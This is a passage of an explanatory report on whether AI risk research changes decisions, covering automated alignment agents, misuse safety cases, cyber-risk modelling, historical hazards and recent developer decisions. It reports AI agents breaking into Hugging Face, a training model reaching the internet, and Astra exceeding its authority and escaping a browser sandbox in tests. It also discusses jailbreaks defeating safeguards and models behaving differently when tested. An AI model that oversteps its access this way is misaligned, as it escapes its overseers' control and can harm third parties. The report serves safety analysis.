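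For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and trained the small model for about half an hour. It then saw the results on three to five benchmarks and tried again. Each result was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

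The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so they couldn't succeed by improving a model on one easy test and neglecting the rest. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each one, their top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison. The improvement was often far from complete. In two runs on flattery, for instance, the full set-up closed about 23% and 29% of the gap. But the results on unseen benchmarks and in the conversations are good evidence that the agents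 had changed the models' behaviour rather than just learned to pass particular tests. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, their gains didn't carry over.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea, and the researchers carried out the 30 ideas they received. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 paid to the people.

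Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents did so many times. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which exaggerates how good the winning method was. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by two points, the luckiest would appear about five points better than it was. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better than the volunteers. The result is decent evidence that agents can search through many ideas cheaply, but it doesn't show whether they would beat people who had the same chance to experiment.

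It also doesn't show what agents could do about a failure that nobody has specified. The unseen benchmarks were new tests of failures the researchers had already named, so success on them doesn't show that the methods would prevent a different kind of failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents need a benchmark to improve against. A future model might have a dangerous tendency that nobody has written a test for, because it is new or because it seemed too minor in earlier models. Existing benchmarks offer little help with this, since of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 tested for known risks in predetermined ways and only two looked for wholly unforeseen behaviour.

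Researchers could learn more by leaving one failure out of the study. If fixing nine kinds of bad behaviour also reduced a tenth, which the agents had not been told about, that would give some reason to hope that the fixes also reduce failures they weren't designed for. The fixes could also make the tenth worse, since Chen and colleagues note that correcting one failure can worsen another. They propose training a program on the history of earlier models to forecast which failures the next generation will have. That might work for failures that develop gradually from known ones, but it would be least reliable for a failure with no precedent.

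The danger is greater where people have to judge the research themselves because no benchmark exists. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if the agents weren't trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be confident in a system that was not safe. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing failures they could measure, so we can learn little from their success about failures that they couldn't measure.

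### Arguing that a safeguard is good enough

A developer that wants to release a model needs to connect its test results to the danger it is worried about, and a safety case is one way to do that. The UK Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts this definition and describes two kinds of safety case that address misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to help an attacker. Once the model is capable enough, the developer needs a control case, in which it argues that safeguards will stop attackers from getting that help.

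*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a control case in detail. The potential attacker is a novice with less than $30,000. The developer pays testers to get forbidden help from the model and records how long each request takes them. If a tester does something that would normally get an account banned, the developer lets them continue but adds the time it would take to open a new account. The developer uses these times to calculate how much work the safeguards add to an attacker's project, then estimates how many novices would still think the project worth the effort.

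Suppose a company's new assistant can help novices write a computer worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine) that could shut down hospital networks. Fifty novices a year start such a project, and we assume for simplicity that everyone who doesn't give up succeeds.

| Situation | Months of work needed | Novices who persist that long | Successful worms per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 24 | 2% | 1 |
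| Assistant without safeguards | 6 | 20% | 10 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 18 | 4% | 2 |

The company has decided to accept at most two extra worms a year. With the safeguards, the assistant adds one, so the company can argue that the assistant is safe enough to release. The company has to support each claim in that argument.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The assistant adds to the danger only by helping novices write worms | Tests of its other abilities and a search for other ways it could cause harm |
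| Fifty novices a year start such a project | Police records and reports from security companies |
| Without safeguards, the assistant reduces the work from 24 months to 6 | A trial with volunteers |
| Getting round the safeguards takes a further 12 months | Testers' attempts to get round them |
| 20% of novices would persist for 6 months, 4% for 18 and 2% for 24 | Expert judgement alone |
| The company will repair a broken safeguard within a month | Its written policy and timed exercises |

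The conclusion depends on the row that rests on judgement alone. If 8% of novices would persist for 18 months instead of 4%, there would be four worms a year with the safeguards. The assistant would be adding three, and the company should not release it. Further testing of the filter would not reveal the mistake, because the safeguards would be the same. Clymer and colleagues also rely partly on surveys of experts for this part of their model. Such estimates may be the best available, but they deserve less weight than a measurement.

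The claim about other dangers is also hard to establish, because the company has to rule out routes to harm that it may not have considered. Tests can show that the assistant fails at the tasks on a list, but not that the list includes every route to harm.

The safeguards may also weaken after release. If someone publishes a jailbreak that anybody can use, the safeguards no longer add 12 months of work, and the assistant is as dangerous as it was without them. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing, offer rewards for new jailbreaks, and forecast the risk a month ahead. If the developer can repair the safeguards within a month, a novice who needs six months of help would lose access long before finishing, though he could keep the answers he already had.

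Writing the case down lets critics challenge a particular step instead of arguing about whether the model is "safe". But Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that people who rely on a written case may still not understand it.

### Putting a number on the benefit

Many companies' safety rules require certain safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, point out that such rules don't measure risk, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient. They propose estimating the expected harm from each type of attack:

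expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attack

They built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, they estimated the harm without AI, then how an AI system with a given score on two hacking benchmarks would change each factor. Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one of the models, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the other models, AI systems played the part of experts. The researchers then combined the estimates by repeated random draws, as in the asteroid calculation, to get a range of possible harms.

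In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems available in 2025 increased the expected harm. No single factor explained most of the increase across the nine. The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the other quantities have no upper limit. But tests of a safeguard also reveal the least about those quantities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

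Their models estimate the effect of AI on attackers, but the same calculation works for the effect of a safeguard. In the worm example, suppose each worm does $20 million of damage. If safeguards reduced the number of worms from ten a year to two, annual damage would fall from $200 million to $40 million, a reduction of $160 million.

This figure is much less certain than it looks. Suppose the share of novices who would persist for 18 months could be between 2% and 10%, and the damage per worm between $5 million and $80 million. With the safeguards, there would then be between one and five worms a year. At worst, the safeguards would prevent five worms that did $5 million of damage each, a benefit of $25 million. At best, they would prevent nine that did $80 million each, a benefit of $720 million. If the safeguards cost $50 million a year, the company couldn't be sure they were worth the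 money.

The proportional benefit is easier to estimate because it doesn't depend on how much damage each worm does. The safeguards would prevent between 50% and 90% of the worms, and therefore the same share of the damage. A company choosing between two filters of equal cost may need only to compare the shares they would prevent. To decide whether the better filter is worth paying for, the company has to estimate the total harm, which depends on the factors that experts disagree about most.

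Neither range accounts for the possibility that anyone can download an equally capable assistant without safeguards. If attackers can switch to one, there will be ten worms a year whatever the company does. The company's filter could then pass every test and stop all users from writing worms with its assistant, without preventing any attacks.

### Measures that limit the damage

Damage limitation is less vulnerable to this problem, because a hospital's ability to recover quickly doesn't depend on which assistant the attacker used. Suppose regular drills halved the damage from each worm in the example, from $20 million to $10 million. If the company's safeguards worked, the drills would save $20 million a year. If all the attackers switched to the other assistant, the safeguards would save nothing, but the drills would save $100 million a year.

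In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) describe where such measures fit:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability ÷ ability to cope

The signs mean only that the factors interact, because nobody has measured them all in the same units. For the hospital, the hazard is the worm, exposure is how many of the hospital's machines the worm can reach, and vulnerability is how easily the worm can infect them. The ability to cope is how well the hospital can treat patients during the attack and recover afterwards.

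Researchers can often measure the last three without waiting for a catastrophe. For example, they could assign 40 hospitals at random to hold regular drills or not, then, without warning, ask each to restore its records from backups. If the hospitals that had practised took two days and the others took six, the researchers would have useful evidence within months. Prevention is harder to measure when catastrophes are rare. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were one in 1,000 and a safeguard halved it, the world could expect one catastrophe every 2,000 years instead of every 1,000. No one could detect that difference from the record of catastrophes in time for it to be useful.

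An incident-response exercise can test the people who would have to act. An AI company could secretly release a jailbreak to its own testers and time how long the staff took to notice it, find someone with the authority to restrict the model, and repair the filter. This would test the claim in the safety case that the company can make repairs within a month. A failure would be especially informative, because a real attack is unlikely to be easier to handle than the exercise. A success would be weaker evidence if the staff knew that an exercise was coming or had practised for that problem.

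With software patching, researchers can count how many machines have received a repair and how quickly. The benefit can extend beyond those machines, because slowing a worm's spread also protects computers without the patch. Suppose each infected computer would infect five others if none had the patch. If 60% had it, each infected computer would infect only two others, but the worm would still spread. If 90% had it, every two infected computers would infect only one more, and the outbreak would die out. This assumes that the patched computers are spread evenly through the network and that the patch always works. Evidence from real attacks is harder to interpret, because organisations that install patches quickly may also be more careful in other ways. A patch also protects only against the weakness it repairs, and an AI system could keep finding new weaknesses faster than defenders can patch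 them.

In pandemic preparedness, engineers can measure how much virus a mask or an air filter removes. Health agencies can measure how long a factory takes to switch to a new vaccine and how long local clinics take to distribute it. An exercise in which the first doses arrived after 200 days would reveal a serious weakness against a virus that spread as fast as omicron, before anyone had died. Researchers can also compare how countries with different levels of preparation fared during covid, but they have to allow for differences in age, wealth and the accuracy of death counts, any of which could make preparation look more or less useful than it was.

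It is hard to infer from these events how well a measure would work in a catastrophe. A hospital might recover from a computer worm in two days because specialists come from elsewhere to help. If the same worm struck 500 hospitals at once, there might not be enough specialists, and each hospital could take weeks. A vaccine plan that worked against covid might fail against an engineered virus that killed enough factory and transport workers to stop production. Still, evidence from drills and limited incidents usually requires less extrapolation than evidence about prevention, because these smaller events test many of the same people, machines and supplies that would be needed in a catastrophe.

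Drills may reveal very little about a loss of control. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that if people lost control of a powerful AI system, their ability to cope might be zero. A company can measure how long its staff take to shut down a model that does nothing to stop them, but that doesn't show whether they could shut down one that had copied itself elsewhere.

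## Did early research lead to better decisions about earlier hazards?

Nobody can yet check whether AI risk research has prevented a catastrophe, but some older hazards have a long enough record to judge. Early research improved decisions about asteroids and the ozone layer. It also helped with tobacco and fossil fuels, but only after long delays. It's still unclear whether research on nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause after a nuclear war) changed any important decision.

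### Asteroids

In 1980 a team led by the physicist Luis Alvarez proposed that an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs. NASA held a workshop on the danger the next year, and in 1992 it completed a study for Congress that estimated how often objects of different sizes hit the Earth. Impacts large enough to ruin harvests worldwide seemed to happen once or twice every million years. In 1998 Congress ordered NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 1 km across, according to ECN (2011). Astronomers passed that goal in 2011, three years late, having found 911 of an estimated 981 large asteroids, VOA reported. None was a threat for the next few centuries, according to Astronomy's *NASA space telescope finds fewer mid-size range asteroids near Earth*.

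The US National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* explains how finding asteroids lowers the estimated risk. Analysts treat the undiscovered ones as a pool, each with a small chance of hitting the Earth. When astronomers find an asteroid and work out its orbit, they remove it from the pool. If all the asteroids they find are harmless, the remaining risk is roughly:

residual risk = original risk × share of asteroids still undiscovered

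NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 large asteroids found and about 50, or 5% of the total, still missing. (The number found is lower than in 2011, probably because astronomers infer size from brightness and have revised some sizes.) If large impacts happen once every 500,000 years, the chance of one in the next century was 1 in 5,000 before the search. It is now about 1 in 92,000, assuming the missing asteroids are as likely to hit as the others were.

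Because of the asteroid search, people now know that they don't need a defence against nearly 900 of the largest objects. If one had been on course to hit, they would probably have had decades to prepare. The past 30 years would have gone much the same without the search, but its findings are useful to anyone choosing between tracking and food stockpiles, as in Barrett's calculation.

The search also showed that most of the undiscovered objects were smaller. In 2005 Congress gave NASA until 2020 to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across, which are large enough to destroy a city. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found that the administration had requested no new money for this and Congress had provided none. By August 2025 astronomers had found 11,373 of these objects, and an estimated 14,000 were still undiscovered. NASA is building an infrared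 telescope to speed up the search, but a lack of funds delayed its projected launch from 2026 to 2028, according to The Washington Times (2026). NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026) now says the launch will be in September 2027 at the earliest.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and frees chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

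Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so it can repeat the cycle thousands of times.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses continued. In 1979, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. It lowered that estimate to 5 to 9% in 1982 and to 2 to 4% in 1984. Then in 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. The forecasters had missed this because their models left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds.

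In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving CFC production by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet announced the aircraft measurements that firmly linked the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine. The treaty included regular scientific reviews, and as the evidence grew stronger, governments agreed in 1990 to eliminate CFCs and in 1992 to do so sooner.

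In 2009 the NASA scientist Paul Newman and his colleagues estimated what would have happened if CFC production had instead grown by 3% a year. In their model, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. This scenario overstates what the 1974 research achieved, because the British station would probably have detected the hole anyway and governments would then have looked for the cause. But thanks to the earlier work, by 1985 scientists already had a likely explanation and diplomats had agreed a framework for negotiations. A treaty followed only two years after the hole was discovered. Saving even a few years mattered, because some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for about a century.

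### Tobacco and fossil fuels

By 1950, British and American researchers had shown that people with lung cancer were much more likely than other hospital patients to have been heavy smokers. The US Surgeon General did not declare smoking a cause of lung cancer until 1964. Warning labels appeared on cigarette packets in 1966, and cigarette advertisements stayed on American television until 1971.

Tobacco companies helped cause this delay by calling for more research. In 1954 they set up a research committee and announced it in newspapers across the country. A tobacco executive later wrote in an internal memo that "doubt is our product". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a cancer doctor who advised Congress in 1965 to "take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". This is a reasonable rule, but researchers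 had already been publishing such evidence for 15 years.

Still, the research saved many lives. Theodore Holford and his colleagues estimated that smoking killed 17.7 million Americans between 1964 and 2012, and that it would have killed 8 million more if people had gone on smoking as they did before the Surgeon General's report. By that estimate, efforts to reduce smoking prevented about 31% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred, and nearly all of those efforts depended on the medical research.

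Scientists also understood the main danger from fossil fuels early. In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C, a range that later work narrowed but did not overturn. From the late 1970s, scientists at the oil company Exxon made forecasts that proved largely accurate. Yet in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer, also quoted by Casper and colleagues, called the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The climate treaty that governments signed in 1992 set no binding limits on emissions. By 2023 the world's yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher than in 1990. Without the research they might be higher still, because governments would have had less reason to subsidise solar and wind power, but nobody can say by how much.

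Casper and colleagues describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Industry resisted action on ozone too, so resistance alone cannot explain why action on tobacco and fossil fuels took longer. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, resisted regulation for years but began to support international limits in 1986, and it could expect to sell the replacements. Cigarette companies had no safe product that their customers wanted as much, and oil companies had no cheap replacement for oil.

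People who ask for more evidence are not always stalling. The tobacco companies were, as their own documents showed. Without such evidence of stalling, it is better to ask what the new research could find and who would act differently because of it.

### Nuclear winter

In December 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published a study of how a large nuclear war would affect the climate. They calculated that smoke from burning cities and forests could block most sunlight for weeks and cool inland areas to between −15 and −25°C, even in summer. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it left out winds and the warming effect of the oceans.

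Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson used a three-dimensional model that included these and found a milder, shorter cooling. They argued in 1986 that the most extreme predictions were very unlikely, and people began to speak of a "nuclear autumn". In 2007 Alan Robock and his colleagues moved the estimates back towards the original claim. In their model, the Sun heated the smoke, which rose high enough to stay aloft for years. They calculated that if a war put 150 million tonnes of smoke into the upper atmosphere, the world would cool by 7 to 8°C on average and still be about 4°C cooler ten years later.

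Researchers now disagree mainly about how much of a city would burn and how much soot would rise above the rain clouds that could wash it out. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would rise that high to cause a nuclear winter. Robock's group objected that the team had assumed too little flammable material. Nobody can settle this by experiment, and wildfires are only a rough guide to burning cities.

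Most of the evidence that the research influenced leaders comes from their own statements. In a 1985 interview, Ronald Reagan mentioned nuclear winter and compared it to a volcanic eruption that had brought snow in July. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that the models of Russian and American scientists had been "a great stimulus" to act. But people sometimes misremember why they made a decision, and a leader may cite science to support a policy he already wanted. The Pentagon accepted in 1985 that nuclear winter was possible, then argued that this strengthened the case for its existing policy of deterrence and missile defence.

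The world's stockpile of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and later fell by more than 80%. The timing fits the idea that the research mattered, but Gorbachev also faced a failing economy, and the Cold War was ending. The two governments would probably have made large cuts without any climate models.

The research also had less room to change decisions than its dramatic conclusions suggest. Leaders already knew that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people through blast, fire and fallout, which was reason enough to avoid one. A worse forecast could only confirm that choice, as with the chief executive who would hold her model back anyway. The research should have mattered more to countries far from the fighting, where people might have survived the war and then starved when harvests failed.

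### Missed warnings and false alarms

Famous cases cannot show how often early warnings turn out to be right. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* tried to look more widely, in two volumes (2001 and 2013). The first had 14 case studies of health and environmental hazards, including asbestos and overfishing. In all of them, authorities had early warnings and failed to prevent the harm. The second volume has nine chapters on further missed warnings about health, including leaded petrol and second-hand smoke, and concludes that there was more than enough evidence to act much earlier in those nine cases.

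But the editors chose their topics with advice from environmental and health scientists, and most of those topics were hazards already known to be real. Such a list is good evidence of how authorities miss warnings, but it can't show how many other warnings were mistaken.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) looked for the opposite error in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They collected 88 cases that critics had called unnecessary regulation and accepted only four as false alarms. Hansen and Tickner later published the full list, with a category for each case, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

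| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The critics' list of false alarms included damage to the ozone layer, global warming, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke, all of which are in the table's first row. This is a good reason to be suspicious of confident claims that a danger is imaginary.

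Hansen and colleagues concluded that concern about false alarms is not a reasonable argument against precaution. Their count is too weak to support this, because it includes 32 undecided cases alongside four false alarms and 28 real risks. If regulators had acted in all 32 undecided cases, the share of false alarms among these 64 cases could be anywhere from 6%, if all 32 proved dangerous, to 56%, if all proved harmless.

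The definition also makes false alarms hard to confirm. A case counted only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner themselves note that scientists rarely declare anything harmless. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people.

In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected that the researchers had labelled many uncertain risks "real" when no harm had been demonstrated. For example, he said they had accepted assumptions about how much contaminated soil children eat as evidence that the danger from dioxin was real. If Cox is right, some of the 28 cases belong in the undecided category.

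The selection of cases is another weakness. The researchers searched for regulations that someone had already called excessive, and a handful of authors supplied most of the examples. This search missed needless rules that nobody wrote about, as well as rules that everyone accepts were justified. Including the justified rules would have made false alarms look rarer. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other analysts might classify some cases differently, but they are confident that the literature contains few genuine false alarms. A better study would start with every warning that scientists published in, say, 1980 and follow each one until researchers could tell whether it had been right.

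One of the four accepted false alarms shows how such an error happens. In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, killing one. The strain resembled the 1918 virus that had killed tens of millions of people, and until then every new strain had led to a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme after reports linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disease. By then about 40 million people had been vaccinated, and the disease affected about one in every 100,000 to 200,000 of them.

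Hansen and Tickner argue that more research could not have prevented this mistake, because nobody could know whether the virus would return. They are probably right, but a different plan could have made the mistake smaller. One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The director of the disease-control agency thought this would be too slow, since people would fall ill while doctors were still distributing doses. His concern was reasonable, but the committee apparently never discussed the option in its formal meeting.

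Even common false alarms can also be worth tolerating if missed warnings do much more damage. The swine flu programme caused some deaths and, with the lawsuits that followed, cost over $200 million, while smoking killed millions. By the threshold formula from the release example, if ignoring a real danger does ten times as much harm as acting on a false one, it is worth acting on any warning with more than a 10% chance of being right.

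### Conditions that made research useful

Four conditions help explain why research led to quicker or more effective action in some cases than in others. The judgements in this table are approximate.

| Hazard | Could people measure the danger? | Was there a substitute? | Who had to act? | Cost of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroids | Yes, from each orbit | None needed | One space agency and some observatories | Low |
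| Ozone loss | Yes, especially after 1985 | Yes, for most uses | A few dozen governments and a small group of producers | Moderate |
| Smoking | Yes, in medical records | None that smokers liked as much | Governments and millions of smokers | High for the companies |
| Global warming | Yes, but slowly | Expensive for decades | Almost every government and business | High |
| Nuclear winter | Only in models | None that leaders trusted | Mainly two rival governments | High, in the leaders' view |

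The table suggests that no single condition is enough. Smoking was easy to measure, but the response was still slow. Only two governments held most nuclear weapons, but each feared that the other would take advantage of any cut it made. Five well-known cases cannot show how much each condition matters, and several tend to occur together.

For AI, the first condition holds only in part. Astronomers can correct a false alarm by continuing to observe. In 2004 they thought the asteroid Apophis might hit the Earth in 2029, and later observations ruled this out. AI researchers can also measure many abilities repeatedly, but a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. They also have no physical quantity that most experts would accept as a direct measure of the danger, as scientists had with the thinning ozone above Antarctica.

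Some uses of AI have substitutes. A company can offer most customers a model that refuses dangerous biology questions. But the same skill makes a model useful for both repairing and attacking software, so it's harder to remove the danger and keep the benefit than it was with CFCs.

The number of actors is more encouraging, because only a few companies build the most capable systems. However, these companies are rivals, as are some of their governments, so in this respect AI resembles nuclear weapons more than CFCs. Once a company lets people download a model, many more people would have to cooperate.

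Some measures are fairly cheap, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or blocking some questions. If researchers find a specific danger that such a measure would prevent, the ozone case gives some reason to hope that companies and governments will respond. Slowing AI development as a whole would cost companies far more, and the histories of tobacco and fossil fuels suggest that strong evidence might not be enough to make it happen quickly.

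Even the successes were slow. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper, and the asteroid survey reached its goal 31 years after Alvarez's proposal. Companies, by contrast, replace their leading AI models within months. Governments could start with a partial cut under the Montreal Protocol and tighten it later because ozone loss was gradual. That approach could suit AI misuse that grows slowly enough for people to notice, but there might be no chance to tighten the rules after a sudden loss of control.

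## Have findings about AI risk changed what developers and governments did?

In 2025 and 2026, AI developers made several important decisions soon after learning something worrying about their models. But incidents, political pressure and commercial plans often favored the same decisions at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much the findings mattered. Timing can rule out some explanations, since a finding cannot have caused a decision that came before it. A close match between finding and response is better evidence, as when a tester reports a hole in a filter and the company closes it. Comparing two similar models that a company treated differently after different test results also helps.

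### Promises made before the test

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specific protective step if a test gives a specific result. For example, the chief executive with the virus trial could promise that if volunteers with her model succeed twice as often as those without it, she will not release the model until testers have failed to get past a new filter. She would make this promise before a rival's launch gave her a reason to explain the result away. If she made it publicly, breaking it would damage her reputation. The laboratory would also know which result would change her decision, so it could plan a trial large enough to detect it.

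The promise has to cover unclear results, which are common. If she promises to take the precaution only if the trial shows that the model is dangerous, she can release the model as it is after a trial too small to settle anything. If she instead promises to take the precaution unless the trial shows that the model is safe, she has to take it after the same trial.

Which promise is better depends largely on the cost of the precaution. In the release example, she needed a 15% probability of danger to justify a delay. The filter that cost 1 would be worth installing at any probability above 1%, so she could sensibly install it even if she thought the model was probably harmless.

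### Claude Opus 4

*Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic's if-then commitments, called its Responsible Scaling Policy, required the company to strengthen its protections if a model reached a capability threshold. As a precaution, the policy also required this if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below the threshold.

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, met the second condition. Anthropic's system card describes a trial in which small groups of people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed the stronger protections, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied them. They included programs that blocked dangerous requests as they arrived, more powerful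 programs that searched afterwards for attempted jailbreaks, and tighter security against theft of the model.

Anthropic released Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4, but with its ordinary protections. The two models had the same maker, were subject to the same laws and received the same publicity, so the difference in their measured abilities better explains why Anthropic treated them differently. This is among the best evidence that a risk finding changed a developer's decision, although Anthropic already knew that Opus 4 was more capable and might have made the same decision without a trial.

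Anthropic had begun building the stronger protections while its best model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not need them, according to the company's report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). As a result, Anthropic did not have to choose between safety and its launch date when the results for Opus 4 arrived. The case shows that a finding can lead a company to switch on a safeguard it has already built, but it's much weaker evidence that a finding would make a company accept a long delay.

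### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic had also promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control it. It dropped that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

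The argument has some force, because attackers can switch to another company's model. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and it based its argument on what those rivals would do, not on new evidence that the danger was smaller. If-then commitments are supposed to hold even when they become hard to keep, but the revision shows that they can guarantee little when the company that made them can also rewrite them.

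The new policy relies more on published risk reports. Outsiders can find weak arguments in these reports, as METR's criticism of the February report shows, but they cannot make the company act on their criticism.

A company can still pause without having promised to. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic later delayed the start of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incident. Anthropic's statement doesn't identify a test result that led to the delay.

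### OpenAI's summer of pauses

The reasons for OpenAI's decisions are harder to identify, because a real incident, the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, was soon followed by an alarming test result. In early August, tests suggested that a different model, Astra, might be exceptionally good at breaking into computers.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| July | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face | Stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access |
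| 7 August | Astra might have critical hacking abilities | Paused work on Astra that fell short of new security rules and monitored all its use of tools |
| By 18 August | No single new finding | Announced a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | The new requirements were in place | Restarted the largest run |
| 1 September | Further tests confirmed Astra's abilities | Announced that few people would get its advanced hacking skills |
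| 20 September | A model in training had reached the internet | Halted training and testing of its most capable models |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra had exceeded its authority in tests | Confirmed that it had cancelled the October release |

OpenAI's if-then commitments are in its Preparedness Framework, which sets levels of dangerous ability. A model is at the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was at this level, and announced this a day later in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

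The evidence was stronger by the time OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into attacks. Because its training data might have included the answers, OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. During this test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a protected browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

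The dates help separate the effects of the incident from those of the tests. OpenAI stopped the research runs before it had Astra's test results, so those results cannot have caused that decision. The tests probably led to the requirement to monitor all of Astra's tool use, because it came with the August finding and applied specifically to Astra.

It is less clear what led to the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries things and learns from the scores it receives. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both the break-in and the Astra results, while *Path to Astra* connects the pause only with the break-in. OpenAI also told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*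 (2026). These accounts are compatible, but they don't show whether OpenAI would have paused if Astra had done badly on the hacking tests.

The pause was also partial, since smaller training runs and tests continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Still, the new measures were expensive, and a company that wanted only good publicity could have found something cheaper. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

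### Astra's restricted release

The Critical rating affected how OpenAI released Astra more clearly than when. OpenAI launched the model two days after announcing the rating, initially for a limited set of organisations. It planned to give the most advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a small group of testers, then to more people working on defence. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

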